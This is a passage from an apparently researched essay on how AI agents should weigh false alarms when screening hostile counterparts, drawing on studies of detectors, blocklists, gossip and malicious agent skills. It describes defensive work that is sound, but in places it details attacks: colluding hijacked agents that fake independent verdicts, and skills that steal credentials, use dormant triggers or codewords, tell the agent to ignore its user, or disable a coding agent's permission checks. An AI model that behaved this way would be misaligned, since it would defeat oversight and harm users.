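If the formula also holds for screeners of agents, 100 of them would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones at a correlation of 0.21, and to about two and a half at Kohli's figure of 0.39. These figures are only a rough guide, because Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, and neither study tested models on rare attackers. Still, if most screeners run on a few similar models, treating their alarms as independent would be unsafe.

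### Shared blocklists

Agents can pool their experience in a blocklist, a shared list of counterparts to avoid. Suppose all 100 screeners have met all 10,000 agents and report every flag, and the list includes an agent once it has enough flags. This table shows how many benign agents end up on the list, and what share of the listed agents are hostile:

| Flags needed | Benign agents listed, independent errors | Precision | Benign agents listed, same detector | Precision |
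|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,333 | 0.2% | 100 | 8% |
| 3 | 793 | 1.2% | 100 | 8% |
| 7 | fewer than 1 | 93% | 100 | 8% |
| 50 | practically 0 | practically 100% | 100 | 8% |

When errors are independent, a list that adds an agent after a single flag blocks 63% of benign agents, and its precision is hardly better than that of picking agents at random. Without the list, each benign agent would lose only about 1% of its partners.

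Requiring three flags reduces the share of benign agents that get listed to 8%, but the list's precision is still lower than that of one alarm from one detector. Three flags from 100 screeners are weak evidence because the other 97 saw nothing wrong, and a hostile agent would have collected about 90 flags. If only three screeners had met an agent and all three had flagged it independently, it would almost certainly be hostile. A blocklist that counts flags should therefore also record how many screeners examined each agent.

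Raising the threshold produces an excellent list if the screeners' errors are independent, but it makes no difference if they share a detector, because each agent then gets either no flags or 100. Real screeners are probably somewhere in between, so the table's last two rows are too optimistic about how independent the errors are.

Copying creates another kind of false agreement. Suppose one agent wrongly flags a counterpart and two others copy the accusation onto their own lists, all in good faith. A fourth agent now sees three accusations. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of hostility by the likelihood ratio of 90 three times, which raises them from 1 to 999 to about 730 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Because there was only one observation, the correct odds are about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%.

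*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) proposes that AI agents pass messages, possibly including trust scores and blocklists, from neighbor to neighbor and wait for independent peers to confirm a report before acting on it. Many agents would witness a real event, but nobody would confirm a lone liar's rumor. However, an agent that hears the same accusation from five neighbors can't tell whether there were five witnesses or one unless each report shows where it originated. If agents automatically copy each other's blocklists, a single flag is enough to block a counterpart everywhere, even if nobody decided that one flag should be enough.

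Attackers can also fake agreement. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in groups of AI agents, describes two hijacked agents that secretly coordinate so that their matching verdicts look like independent evidence. The two could clear each other or get a benign rival onto a blocklist.

### What false accusations do to a population

The calculations so far count flags and listings. The effect of these on a population depends on how agents respond to them, and the evidence about those responses comes mainly from experiments with people, computer simulations and the history of Wikipedia.

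*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports the most direct experiment. Its 192 participants played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 units of play money and could pay some into a common pot. Each unit in the pot gave all four players 0.4 units, so paying in helped the group but cost the individual money. In most groups, players then saw how much each of the others appeared to have paid and could spend money to punish them.

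People punished more often, though a little less severely, when the information was unreliable. They punished at 13% of opportunities when it was always right and at 25% when it was wrong half the time.

Punishment led people who had paid less than average to pay more in the next round. But those who had paid at least the average reduced their next payment by about half a unit for each point of punishment. Players earned an average of 36.7 units a round with accurate information. When half the information was wrong, they earned 31.2, less than the roughly 35 units that similar groups earned with no option to punish.

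The 10,000-counterpart example is worse than the experiment in one respect, because 92% of its alarms are false. But people who paid too little were common in the experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when offenders are rare. Players also weren't told who had punished whom, so they could withdraw their cooperation but couldn't take revenge on a particular accuser.

Simulations of reputation show how one false accusation can lead to others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) simulates 90 players who decide whether to help each other and judge each other's decisions. A third help those they consider good, a third help everyone, and a third help nobody. Without errors, the first group identifies everyone correctly. When observers misread 5% of actions, members of the first group wrongly consider one another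 bad 11.6% of the time.

The extra errors come from disagreement about who is good. Suppose Ann misreads something Ben did and refuses to help him. Carl, who still thinks well of Ben, sees the refusal and decides that Ann is bad. Ann's misreading has now damaged both Ben's reputation and her own, even though no one retaliated.

Random forgiveness doesn't solve this. When players sometimes gave a good rating to someone who had earned a bad one, they rated each other bad slightly more often, and rated players who helped nobody as good almost twice as often. Forgiving someone caused new disagreements with players who had not forgiven them.

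Earlier work had found that a group of eight well-known rules for judging others could sustain cooperation. According to Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, most of the eight stop being stable when players misread actions. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that cooperation can survive such errors if players give each other graded scores rather than labels of "good" or "bad".

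Shared reputations can also help AI agents cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents exchange free-form gossip about one another. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read it before deciding how to act. Those agents are selfish rather than hostile, so the experiment doesn't show how gossip works when almost every accusation is false.

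### When benign agents leave

Wrongly accused agents may go elsewhere. The best evidence comes from *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), a study of how Wikipedia treated new editors. Volunteers judged from samples of newcomers' first edits which newcomers meant well. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

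Newcomers who had an edit reverted were less likely to stay, even after the researchers accounted for the year they joined and how much they had edited. They were even less likely to stay if the edit was reverted by a program or by someone using a semi-automatic tool, although that estimate is imprecise. These tools also made it harder to resolve misunderstandings. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, editors who used the fast reviewing tool Huggle replied only 7% of the time, while those who reverted by hand replied more than half the time.

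More reverts can't explain the whole 14-percentage-point fall in the share of well-meaning newcomers who stayed. The share with a reverted edit rose by about 12 points. Even if all of these additional newcomers would otherwise have stayed, the share who stayed would have fallen by only about 12 points. If they had been no more likely to stay than anyone else, it would have fallen by about 3. Other changes, such as the deletion of new articles, must account for much of the rest. About a fifth of all newcomers were vandals or otherwise acting in bad faith, so Wikipedia's reviewers weren't looking for anything very rare.

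*Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016) also suggests that false accusations drive people away. In this experiment, players could move between groups with different systems of punishment. The appeal of a central authority depended on how well players could observe one another and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment.

If benign agents leave and hostile ones stay, the base rate rises. No one seems to have measured this in a population of AI agents, but the example shows how large the effect could be. If every benign agent left after its first false flag, a single screener would drive out about 100 of the 9,990, and the base rate would hardly change. With all 100 independent screeners, only about 3,657 would remain. If the 10 hostile agents all stayed, or came back under new names, the base rate would then rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 367.

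The precision of a single alarm would then rise from 8% to 20%. An operator who looked only at precision would see an improvement, even though nearly two thirds of the benign agents had left. The result would be different if screening also drove away hostile agents.

### The cost of missing an attacker

Trusting a hostile agent can be a worse mistake than falsely accusing a benign one. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated agents that formed groups, paid into a common pot and gossiped about who had contributed. Mistaking a cooperative agent for a cheat did little harm. In groups of four, cooperation survived until agents misheard nearly half of the good reports. Mistaking a cheat for a cooperative agent did more damage because it let cheats into new groups. Giardini and Vilone suggest that agents should presume guilt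 in doubtful cases.

That advice suits a population in which cheating competes with cooperation and spreads if it brings an advantage. It is less convincing when 999 agents in 1,000 are benign. The simulation also leaves out malicious gossip, which would be an obvious way to exploit a presumption of guilt.

A better argument for acting on alarms, even ones that are probably false, is that one attack may do far more harm than one lost deal. In the 10,000-counterpart example, an agent that refuses every flagged counterpart loses about 100 harmless deals and prevents 9 attacks. That is worthwhile if an attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a lost deal. If an attack does as much harm as losing 1,000 deals, the agent avoids harm equal to 9,000 lost deals by giving up about 100.

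The rarity of attacks still matters, because it raises the damage needed to justify a refusal. At the base rate of hidden attacks on GitHub, about 1 in 3.3 million, an alarm from the same detector would justify refusing a deal only if an attack did more harm than losing about 37,000 deals.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, and their chance of getting through at least once grows by the same formula as the chance of at least one false alarm. A hostile agent has a 10% chance of getting past the detector on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in 10 tries and almost certainly succeeds within 100. If everyone shares a detector that makes the same mistake every time, most attackers never get through, but one that does can attack everyone.

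A missed attacker may harm more than the first agent it meets. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile content passes through honest agents until it reaches one that can do damage. In Vaid's experiment, cheating also spread through networks of AI agents from a single planted cheater. Estimates of the harm from a missed attacker should include this later harm.

If the risk of unlimited damage justifies acting on every alarm, however unlikely it is to be true, it also justifies refusing counterparts that raise no alarm. In the example, 1 of the 9,891 unflagged counterparts is hostile. If an attack did more damage than about 9,890 deals are worth, the agent should refuse all the unflagged counterparts too, and the detector would be useless. An agent that faces such a threat and still wants to deal with strangers has to limit the damage any one of them can do, whether or not there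 is an alarm.

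## What makes an alarm worth acting on

In the example with 10,000 counterparts, a flagged counterpart has about an 8% chance of being hostile. Whether that is enough to justify acting depends on what the agent plans to do. The agent can often get a better estimate before it has to decide.

### Testing again

The simplest way to learn more is to test the flagged counterparts again. After one alarm, the odds of hostility in the example are 90 to 999. Suppose a second test has the same error rates, and so the same likelihood ratio of 90, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A second alarm then raises the odds to 8,100 to 999, a probability of 89%.

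A retest of the counterparts that set off the first alarm flags about 8 of the 9 hostile ones but only 1 of the 100 benign ones. This removes nearly all the false alarms, though the agent misses about one more attacker on average.

A retest helps this much only if its false alarms are independent of the first test's. Suppose half of the benign counterparts that set off the first alarm also set off the second, because whatever looked odd about them still looks odd. The retest then leaves 50 benign counterparts instead of 1, and precision is only 14%. Among counterparts already flagged once, the retest flags 90% of the hostile and 50% of the benign, so its likelihood ratio is 1.8 rather than 90.

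| Share of false alarms that repeat | Benign counterparts with two alarms | Precision after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 89% |
| 8% | 8 | 50% |
| 25% | 25 | 24% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% |

Some detectors repeat all of their mistakes when rerun on the same input. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) had a language model judge the same 1,000 messages twice, with settings that minimize randomness. It gave identical verdicts and risk scores both times, so the second run added no information.

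Textbook examples usually assume that successive tests make independent errors. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) describes 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. A mammogram flags 80 of the 100 and 950 of the others, for a precision of 8%. Ultrasound then flags 76 of the 80 and 74 of the 950, which raises precision to 51%. But if the same harmless lump looks suspicious in both images, the true precision is lower. A biopsy, the usual last step in breast screening, avoids much of this problem because it examines the tissue itself.

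### When detectors share their mistakes

Gosmar and Dahl's experiment also shows how much two different detectors can overlap. Their Sentinel Agents are programs that monitor messages among a group of agents and report to a coordinator, which can quarantine a suspect. The prototype combined four text patterns, a check for unusual behavior such as bursts of messages, and a language model, Gemma 4 12B. Gosmar and Dahl tested it on 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, all synthetic.

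On its own, the language model caught 419 attacks and flagged 57 benign messages, a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. Flagging a message when either the model or one of the other two detectors raised an alarm increased the false-alarm rate to 16.8% and caught no additional attacks.

Raising an alarm only when both the text patterns and the model flagged a message worked badly too. The patterns wrongly flagged 50 benign messages. If the model's errors had been independent, it would have wrongly flagged about 6 of those messages, but it flagged 23. This rule caught only 130 attacks. A joint alarm had a likelihood ratio of 5.7, compared with 7.4 for the model used alone, so it was slightly weaker evidence of an attack.

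The test was unusually hard for the patterns because many of the benign messages were designed to contain the phrases the patterns search for. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. Still, a benign message that quotes an attack can cause a false alarm with both a text pattern and a language model, for much the same reason.

Combining detectors looked better with a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, which caught 217 attacks and flagged only 11 benign messages. Accepting an alarm from any detector raised the attacks caught to 276 and the false alarms to 58. Catching 59 more attacks with 47 more false alarms seems worthwhile when half the messages are attacks, as in this test, but if 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would add about 800 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

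### From 98,380 skills to 157

A second test is most useful when it checks for something the first one couldn't detect. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues used three very different checks to look for malicious skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. They gathered 98,380 skills from two public collections in January 2026. A skill usually runs with all of its user's privileges, and one disguised as a calculator gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

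The researchers began with a static check, which examines a skill without running it. It looked for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or instructions for an agent to ignore its user. A language model helped read the instructions. The check flagged 4,287 skills.

Each flagged skill then ran several times in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded the skill's behavior and contained fake passwords as bait. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. 762 skills did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

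| Stage | Skills remaining | Share confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by the static check | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Flagged in the sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 100%, by definition |

If these 157 were the only malicious skills, the static check raised the odds that a flagged skill was malicious about 24-fold, and the sandbox raised them another 7-fold. Code that reads a password may belong to a legitimate program that needs it to log in, and watching where the password goes often settles the question when reading the code does not. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers did not confirm were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, which do suspicious-looking things for good reasons.

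The order of the checks also kept the work manageable. Computers processed the whole collection in about three days, and people had to review fewer than 1 skill in 100.

How well the early stages worked depends on what they missed, so the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed. They judged 4.9% to be legitimate security tools and 1.9% to be attacks that needed more than one session to work. The other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code that runs only under conditions the sandbox had not met, such as a certain date or a particular kind of server.

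Extrapolating from the sample to all 4,130 alarms the sandbox discarded gives about 78 missed attacks. Counting them raises the base rate from 0.16% to 0.24% and the static check's precision from 3.7% to 5.5%. But if the roughly 3,850 skills with dormant triggers are also hostile, the base rate is about 4%, the static check's precision is about 95%, and most of the alarms the sandbox discarded were true.

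The study doesn't settle which reading is right, calling the dormant skills "potential threats" in one sentence and "dormant malware" in another. Legitimate software also contains plenty of code that runs only under certain conditions. But only about 1 in 20 of the sampled skills was a legitimate tool, which would be odd if most of the 605 skills that the reviewers left unconfirmed were legitimate. The safest conclusion is that 0.16% is a lower bound and the true rate could be more than 20 times higher. Any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern would raise it further.

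Liu and colleagues also report a precision of 99.6% for the whole process, in a test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. At a base rate of 0.16%, the same likelihood ratio would give a precision of about 28%. That figure is probably too high, because the benign examples came from skills that the static check had not flagged, which left out the password managers and security tools that are hardest to tell from attacks.

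### A cheap screen that only escalates

Anthropic uses a similar division of labor on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage detector of weapons-related jailbreaks. A probe, a tiny classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, checks every exchange between a user and the model. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of both scores determines whether the system refuses.

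For a month from December 1, 2025, the system ran in the background on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so only about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. If the probe alone had decided what to refuse, it would have blocked about 1 in 18 of all exchanges.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to referring a request to a manager. A false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing time, and the user never notices it. The probe can therefore have a low threshold and catch more attacks.

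Anthropic contrasts the 0.05% with 0.38% for its earlier system. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which found that the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Most of the improvement since then did not come from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic. A single large classifier that read every exchange refused 0.038%, less than the cascade.

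The cascade's main advantage over that single classifier is that it needs only about a fortieth of the computing. It also benefits from combining two kinds of evidence, since the probe uses the model's internal activity and the larger classifier uses the text. On a collection of attempted jailbreaks, the probe's and larger classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the combination caught more attempts than either did alone.

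A screen that needs little compute can also settle the obvious cases, both benign and hostile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, so that only exchanges scoring between them go to a language model, which needs more compute. Gosmar and Dahl similarly let their two most reliable text patterns raise an alarm on their own and left every other decision to Gemma. The results were the same as Gemma's alone, but 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed the model, which took about nine seconds per message on a laptop. A screen that can raise an alarm on its own needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only sends cases for further review.

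### Better starting odds

An agent can also improve precision by choosing what to screen. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI uses a fast filter to decide whether a conversation is about biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only if it is.

Suppose 9 of the 10 hostile counterparts in the example ask for something that could do damage, such as a password or a payment, and 5% of the benign ones do. If the agent screens only those requests, it flags about 8 hostile counterparts and 5 benign ones. Precision rises from 8% to 62%. The agent doesn't screen the tenth hostile counterpart, but that one hasn't asked for anything dangerous.

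The gain is smaller if benign counterparts that make risky requests also look more suspicious. If the detector flags 5% of them instead of 1%, precision falls to 24%. A harmless-looking message can contain hidden instructions, so it is safer to judge risk by what the agent is about to do than by what the message seems to ask for.

Verifying identity can also change the odds. In the skills study, a single publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills and named each after a different brand. Checking whether the brand had published the skill should have exposed this. Another malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate one with three lines added, so the original's good reputation was no evidence that the copy was safe.

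But an identity check shows whose credentials a counterpart holds, so it doesn't help if an attacker has stolen them. Of the 157 malicious skills, 107 contained methods for getting passwords, access tokens or other credentials. A hijacked agent also passes the check, because it is the agent it claims to be.

Suppose a hostile counterpart attacks in one deal out of ten, chosen at random. After 50 deals without an attack, the odds that a counterpart is hostile are about 190 times lower than at the start. Even if it then sets off an alarm, the chance that it is hostile is only about 1 in 2,200. However, a track record only shows past behavior, and a patient attacker can behave well until a deal is large enough to be worth attacking. Two of the malicious skills did nothing harmful until they received a codeword.

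Newcomers have no record, and attackers who lose their reputation may return as newcomers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 counterparts are new, including 8 of the 10 hostile ones. An alarm about a newcomer would have a 42% chance of being right, compared with 2% for an established counterpart, so it is reasonable to take alarms about newcomers more seriously. But 992 of the 1,000 newcomers are benign, and refusing all newcomers would repeat on a larger scale what Wikipedia did to its well-meaning new editors. Starting with small deals lets newcomers build a record while they can do little damage.

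### How likely is likely enough

The probability at which a response becomes worthwhile depends on the harm from two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart is hostile. Let *A* be the harm from responding to a benign counterpart (a false accusation), and let *M* be the preventable harm from not responding to a hostile one (a miss).

Responding to a benign counterpart costs *A*, and this happens with probability 1 − *p*. Failing to respond to a hostile one costs *M*, with probability *p*. Responding is therefore better on average when

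$$p \times M > (1 - p) \times A$$

and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

$$p > \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The next table applies this to three responses, with all harm measured in lost deals. An attack counts as 50 lost deals. That number and the other harm figures are invented.

| Response | Harm if benign (*A*) | Harm prevented if hostile (*M*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test again | 0.1 | 45 | 0.2% |
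| Refuse the deal | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Retaliate after refusing | 200 | 20 | 91% |

An 8% chance that the counterpart is hostile gives the agent good reason to test again or refuse the deal, but not nearly enough to retaliate. If it retaliated, it would punish 11 benign counterparts for each hostile one. Even two independent alarms raise the chance only to 89%, just short of the threshold for retaliation. That threshold is so high because refusing the deal has already prevented the attack, so retaliation can prevent only what the attacker might do later.

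Both milder responses are above their break-even points, so the agent must choose between them. Refusing all the flagged counterparts blocks about 100 harmless deals and lets one attack through, for a total harm of 150. Testing again and refusing only after a second alarm reduces the total to about 106 if the errors are independent. If half of the false alarms repeat, the total is about 155, slightly worse than refusing at once.

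Much of the harm from a false accusation falls on the benign counterpart, so an agent that considers only its own losses will set *A* too low and accuse too readily.

Some responses also require knowing what kind of attack is under way. Revoking a stolen password helps against an impostor but not against an agent following planted instructions. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma detected 44 of 50 identity attacks but put only 8 in the right category. A coordinator that relied on those categories would often have chosen the wrong response.

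An operator that controls a suspected agent may be able to correct it instead of removing it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested a system that detects unusual internal activity in an agent's language model and pushes that activity back toward normal. Groups of agents completed 97% of their tasks with this system, compared with 83% with methods that isolate suspects. The system was also better at detecting compromised agents, which may explain part of the difference. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which an agent rarely has when it deals with a stranger.

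### Waiting before acting

A company that suspects one of its computer users can also keep watching before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait after an alarm. The best policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the article also proposes a simpler one that doesn't require planning far ahead. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than policies that companies often use, including "m-strike" policies, under which a company acts after a set number of alarms.

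Observing a flagged counterpart for one more session can make the decision easier. In the 10,000-counterpart example, if the detector's errors are independent from session to session, a second alarm raises the probability of hostility from 8% to 89%, while no alarm lowers it to 0.9%. A real attacker can do damage in the meantime, so waiting makes more sense when damage builds up slowly than when a single action could be disastrous.

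Strike policies are unfair to busy counterparts. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a benign counterpart collects its third false alarm after an average of 300 sessions, so a three-strike policy would label every benign counterpart hostile if it stayed long enough. Repeated behavior can also be misleading. In a separate test, Gosmar and Dahl's behavioral check flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had good reason to repeat a question.

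### Why reed warblers accept suspicious eggs

Reed warblers face a similar decision when an egg in their nest looks wrong. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the warblers' own, and the cuckoo chick throws the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* explains that warblers' own eggs vary in appearance. A bird that is too strict will therefore sometimes throw out its own egg, while one that is too lenient may raise a cuckoo.

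Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) argued that whether a warbler should accept or reject a suspicious egg depends on how often warblers mistake their own eggs for a cuckoo's and how likely it is that a cuckoo has visited the nest. When cuckoos are rare, a warbler does better to accept the egg.

In a simplified example, a warbler lays four eggs, and a visiting cuckoo replaces one of them with its own. The warbler loses one chick if it wrongly throws out an egg, and its three remaining chicks if it wrongly keeps the cuckoo's. It should therefore throw out an egg only if the probability that the egg is a cuckoo's exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose an egg's unusual appearance multiplies the odds of a cuckoo by 5. If cuckoos visit 5% of nests, the chance that the egg is a cuckoo's is 21%, and the warbler should keep it. If they visit 20% of nests, the chance is 56%, and the warbler should throw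 it out.

Reed warblers seem to respond to the base rate without doing this calculation. Thorogood and Davies (2013) report that the birds adjusted their defenses over three decades as cuckoos declined. Biologists analyze egg rejection with signal detection theory, in which the threshold for rejecting an egg depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake, as Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) discuss in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*.

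### Protection that needs no verdict

An agent can make hostile counterparts less dangerous by limiting what all its counterparts can do, whether or not they have been flagged. It might give them read-only access, a temporary password or a small spending limit.

Suppose such limits reduce the harm from an attack from 50 lost deals to 5. The total harm from all 10,000 counterparts, leaving aside the cost of the limits themselves, is then:

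| Policy | Harm from attacks | Harmless deals refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Refuse flagged counterparts | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Limit permissions | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Do both | 5 | 100 | 105 |

With the limits in place, refusing flagged counterparts does more harm than good. Refusal is now worthwhile only if the probability that a counterpart is hostile exceeds 17%, up from 2% before, and a flagged counterpart has only an 8% probability of being hostile. A second test would still be worthwhile if it took little effort.

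Limiting permissions may also make a counterpart less useful. If limits reduced the value of every deal by 1%, the loss would equal the value of about 100 deals, and limiting permissions would be no better than refusing flagged counterparts. Limits therefore make most sense for permissions that a counterpart rarely needs or that could do a lot of damage.

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict what skills can do, since most run with far more access than they need. Software outside the agent has to enforce those restrictions, because a hostile skill can tell the agent to ignore an instruction to ask for permission. Three of the malicious skills used a setting that turns off a coding agent's permission checks, and another forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user a question.
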